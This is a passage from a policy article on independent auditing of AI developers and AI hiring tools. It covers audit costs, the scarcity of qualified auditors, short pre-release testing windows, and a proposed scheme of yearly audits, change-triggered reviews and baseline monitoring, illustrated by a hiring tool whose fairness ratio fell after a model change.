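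People can also do the checking. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with about the same access as the companies' own risk teams. Brundage and colleagues mention that US regulators already embed staff in nuclear plants and in financial institutions whose failure could threaten the whole system.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But Chiodo also fears that evaluators who have a desk and a badge at the company and are invited to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards said the arrangement was likely to lead to "cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators every year or so would help, but they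 would leave just as they had learned how the company works.

### What audits cost, and who is available to do them

Massachusetts legislators are considering a bill that would require frontier developers to undergo an outside compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months (Irwin, 2026, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*).

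Based on Brundage and colleagues' estimate for their lowest assurance level, four audits would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million. That is less than 0.5% of revenue for the smallest company that needs an audit in Illinois, so large developers can afford it. A start-up that sells a hiring tool could not, although auditing one tool with a narrow purpose is a much smaller job and should cost far less.

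The shortage of auditors is harder to solve with money. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whose courses teach some of the relevant skills, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved. Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law requires an audit from a profession that does not exist. Chiodo believes that nobody can audit work they don't understand, so an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team.

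Change triggers would add to the demand for audit teams. If the Massachusetts schedule applied to six developers and each assignment kept one team busy for two months, the 24 assignments would need four teams working all year. If each developer also released six models a year, and every release triggered another two-month review, ten teams would be needed. Staffing them could be hard, because each team would need specialists in several fields, and some of the best candidates work for the developers or own shares in them.

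Nat Purser works on US policy at AVERI, a non-profit that designs audit standards and employs Brundage. Purser told Irwin that ongoing auditing is "a really intensive ask" but probably not insurmountable. Representative Sara Jacobs, who is drafting a federal bill, wants the government to do some of the auditing until there are enough independent auditors. To add auditors, Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, since many already have the technical skills and could use the income.

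Time is also scarce. Gomez and colleagues describe a rapid review, which gives only limited assurance, as taking six to eight weeks. If major models come out every 110 days, a review that starts on release day will take up 40% to 50% of the time before the next release. Several people who test frontier models told Axios that they now get far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit.

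Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blames the voluntary arrangement, in which testers have to stay on good terms with companies because the companies choose whether to give them access. If that is right, hiring more auditors will not be enough, because a larger team would still have only three days and a shared connection. A law that required access or a minimum testing period would help these testers more than one that only required more tests.

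### When a review delays a repair

Reviewing every change before it takes effect also delays the changes that fix problems. In the example, the August retraining improved the tool. If the vendor had had to wait six to eight weeks for a review, the version that scored 0.76 would have ranked another 6,000 to 8,000 women.

The scheme could let the vendor install a repair immediately and have the auditor review it afterwards, but some vendors would then be tempted to describe every update as a repair. It would be sensible to require the vendor to first run the new version on a fixed set of cases, show that it does better on the fault and no worse on the other measures, and tell the auditor the same day. A genuine repair should pass this test easily. The auditor would still need to review it fully within a couple of months, because a hurried fix can cause problems that the fixed cases do not cover.

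### What a combined scheme would need

Fixed dates, triggers and continuous checks fail in different circumstances, so there is a good case for using all three. A yearly audit would cover the vendor's procedures, an extra review would follow each large change, and automatic measurement would track everything that can shift between those reviews. Brundage and colleagues propose much the same division for frontier developers. A scheme that applied it to a hiring tool would need at least four things that most current schemes lack or only partly provide.

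Checking for changes after an audit would require a record of exactly what the auditor examined: the model version, the prompt, the ranking component, the settings that customers can change and the permitted uses. The vendor can control most of these. If the model's supplier offers no way to verify which model is answering, the vendor can at least save the model's replies to a fixed set of requests, then repeat the requests regularly and compare the replies.

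The vendor would also have to tell the auditor whenever anything in that record changed. This should include every change, however small, so that the vendor does not decide which ones are significant. A vendor might edit its prompt 50 times a year, so most notices would have to be automatic, with software flagging the few that need a person's attention. The vendor's contracts would have to place the same duty on its clients and on the supplier, since only the supplier knew about the redirect in May.

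Auditors could then compare each new version with a baseline. The vendor would save the audited version's rankings of several thousand CVs and run every later version on the same CVs. The auditor should keep some of them secret, so that the vendor cannot tune the tool to them, and should replace a few each year.

The rule for suspending the certificate needs the most care. Suspending it after every reported change would punish honest vendors, while those that reported nothing would keep their certificates. It would be better to reserve immediate suspension for changes that the vendor knew about and concealed. A bad measurement could lead first to a public warning, then to suspension if the vendor had not fixed the problem within, say, 30 days. Employers also need to know in advance whether they must stop using the tool during a suspension, since they will still have vacancies to fill.

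Under such a scheme the supplier would have announced the redirect, and the vendor would have run the new model on the saved CVs and found a ratio of about 0.76. Customers would have seen a warning in May. With 30 days to act, the vendor would have had to bring its August retraining forward to mid-June, and the faulty version would have ranked about 4,400 women instead of 13,000. The retrained tool's 0.82 would have ended the warning, but the auditor should still have come back because that ratio is well below the original 0.90.

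The scheme would offer less protection against the tool's use for promotions in November. The saved CVs all come from job applicants, so none of the measurements would show how the tool ranks existing staff. The certificate could name hiring as the only approved use, and the contract could require the client to ask before using the tool for anything else. If the client didn't ask, the vendor might still notice that everyone listed as an applicant to one company that month already worked there, but only if it checked who was being ranked as well as how the tool ranked them.
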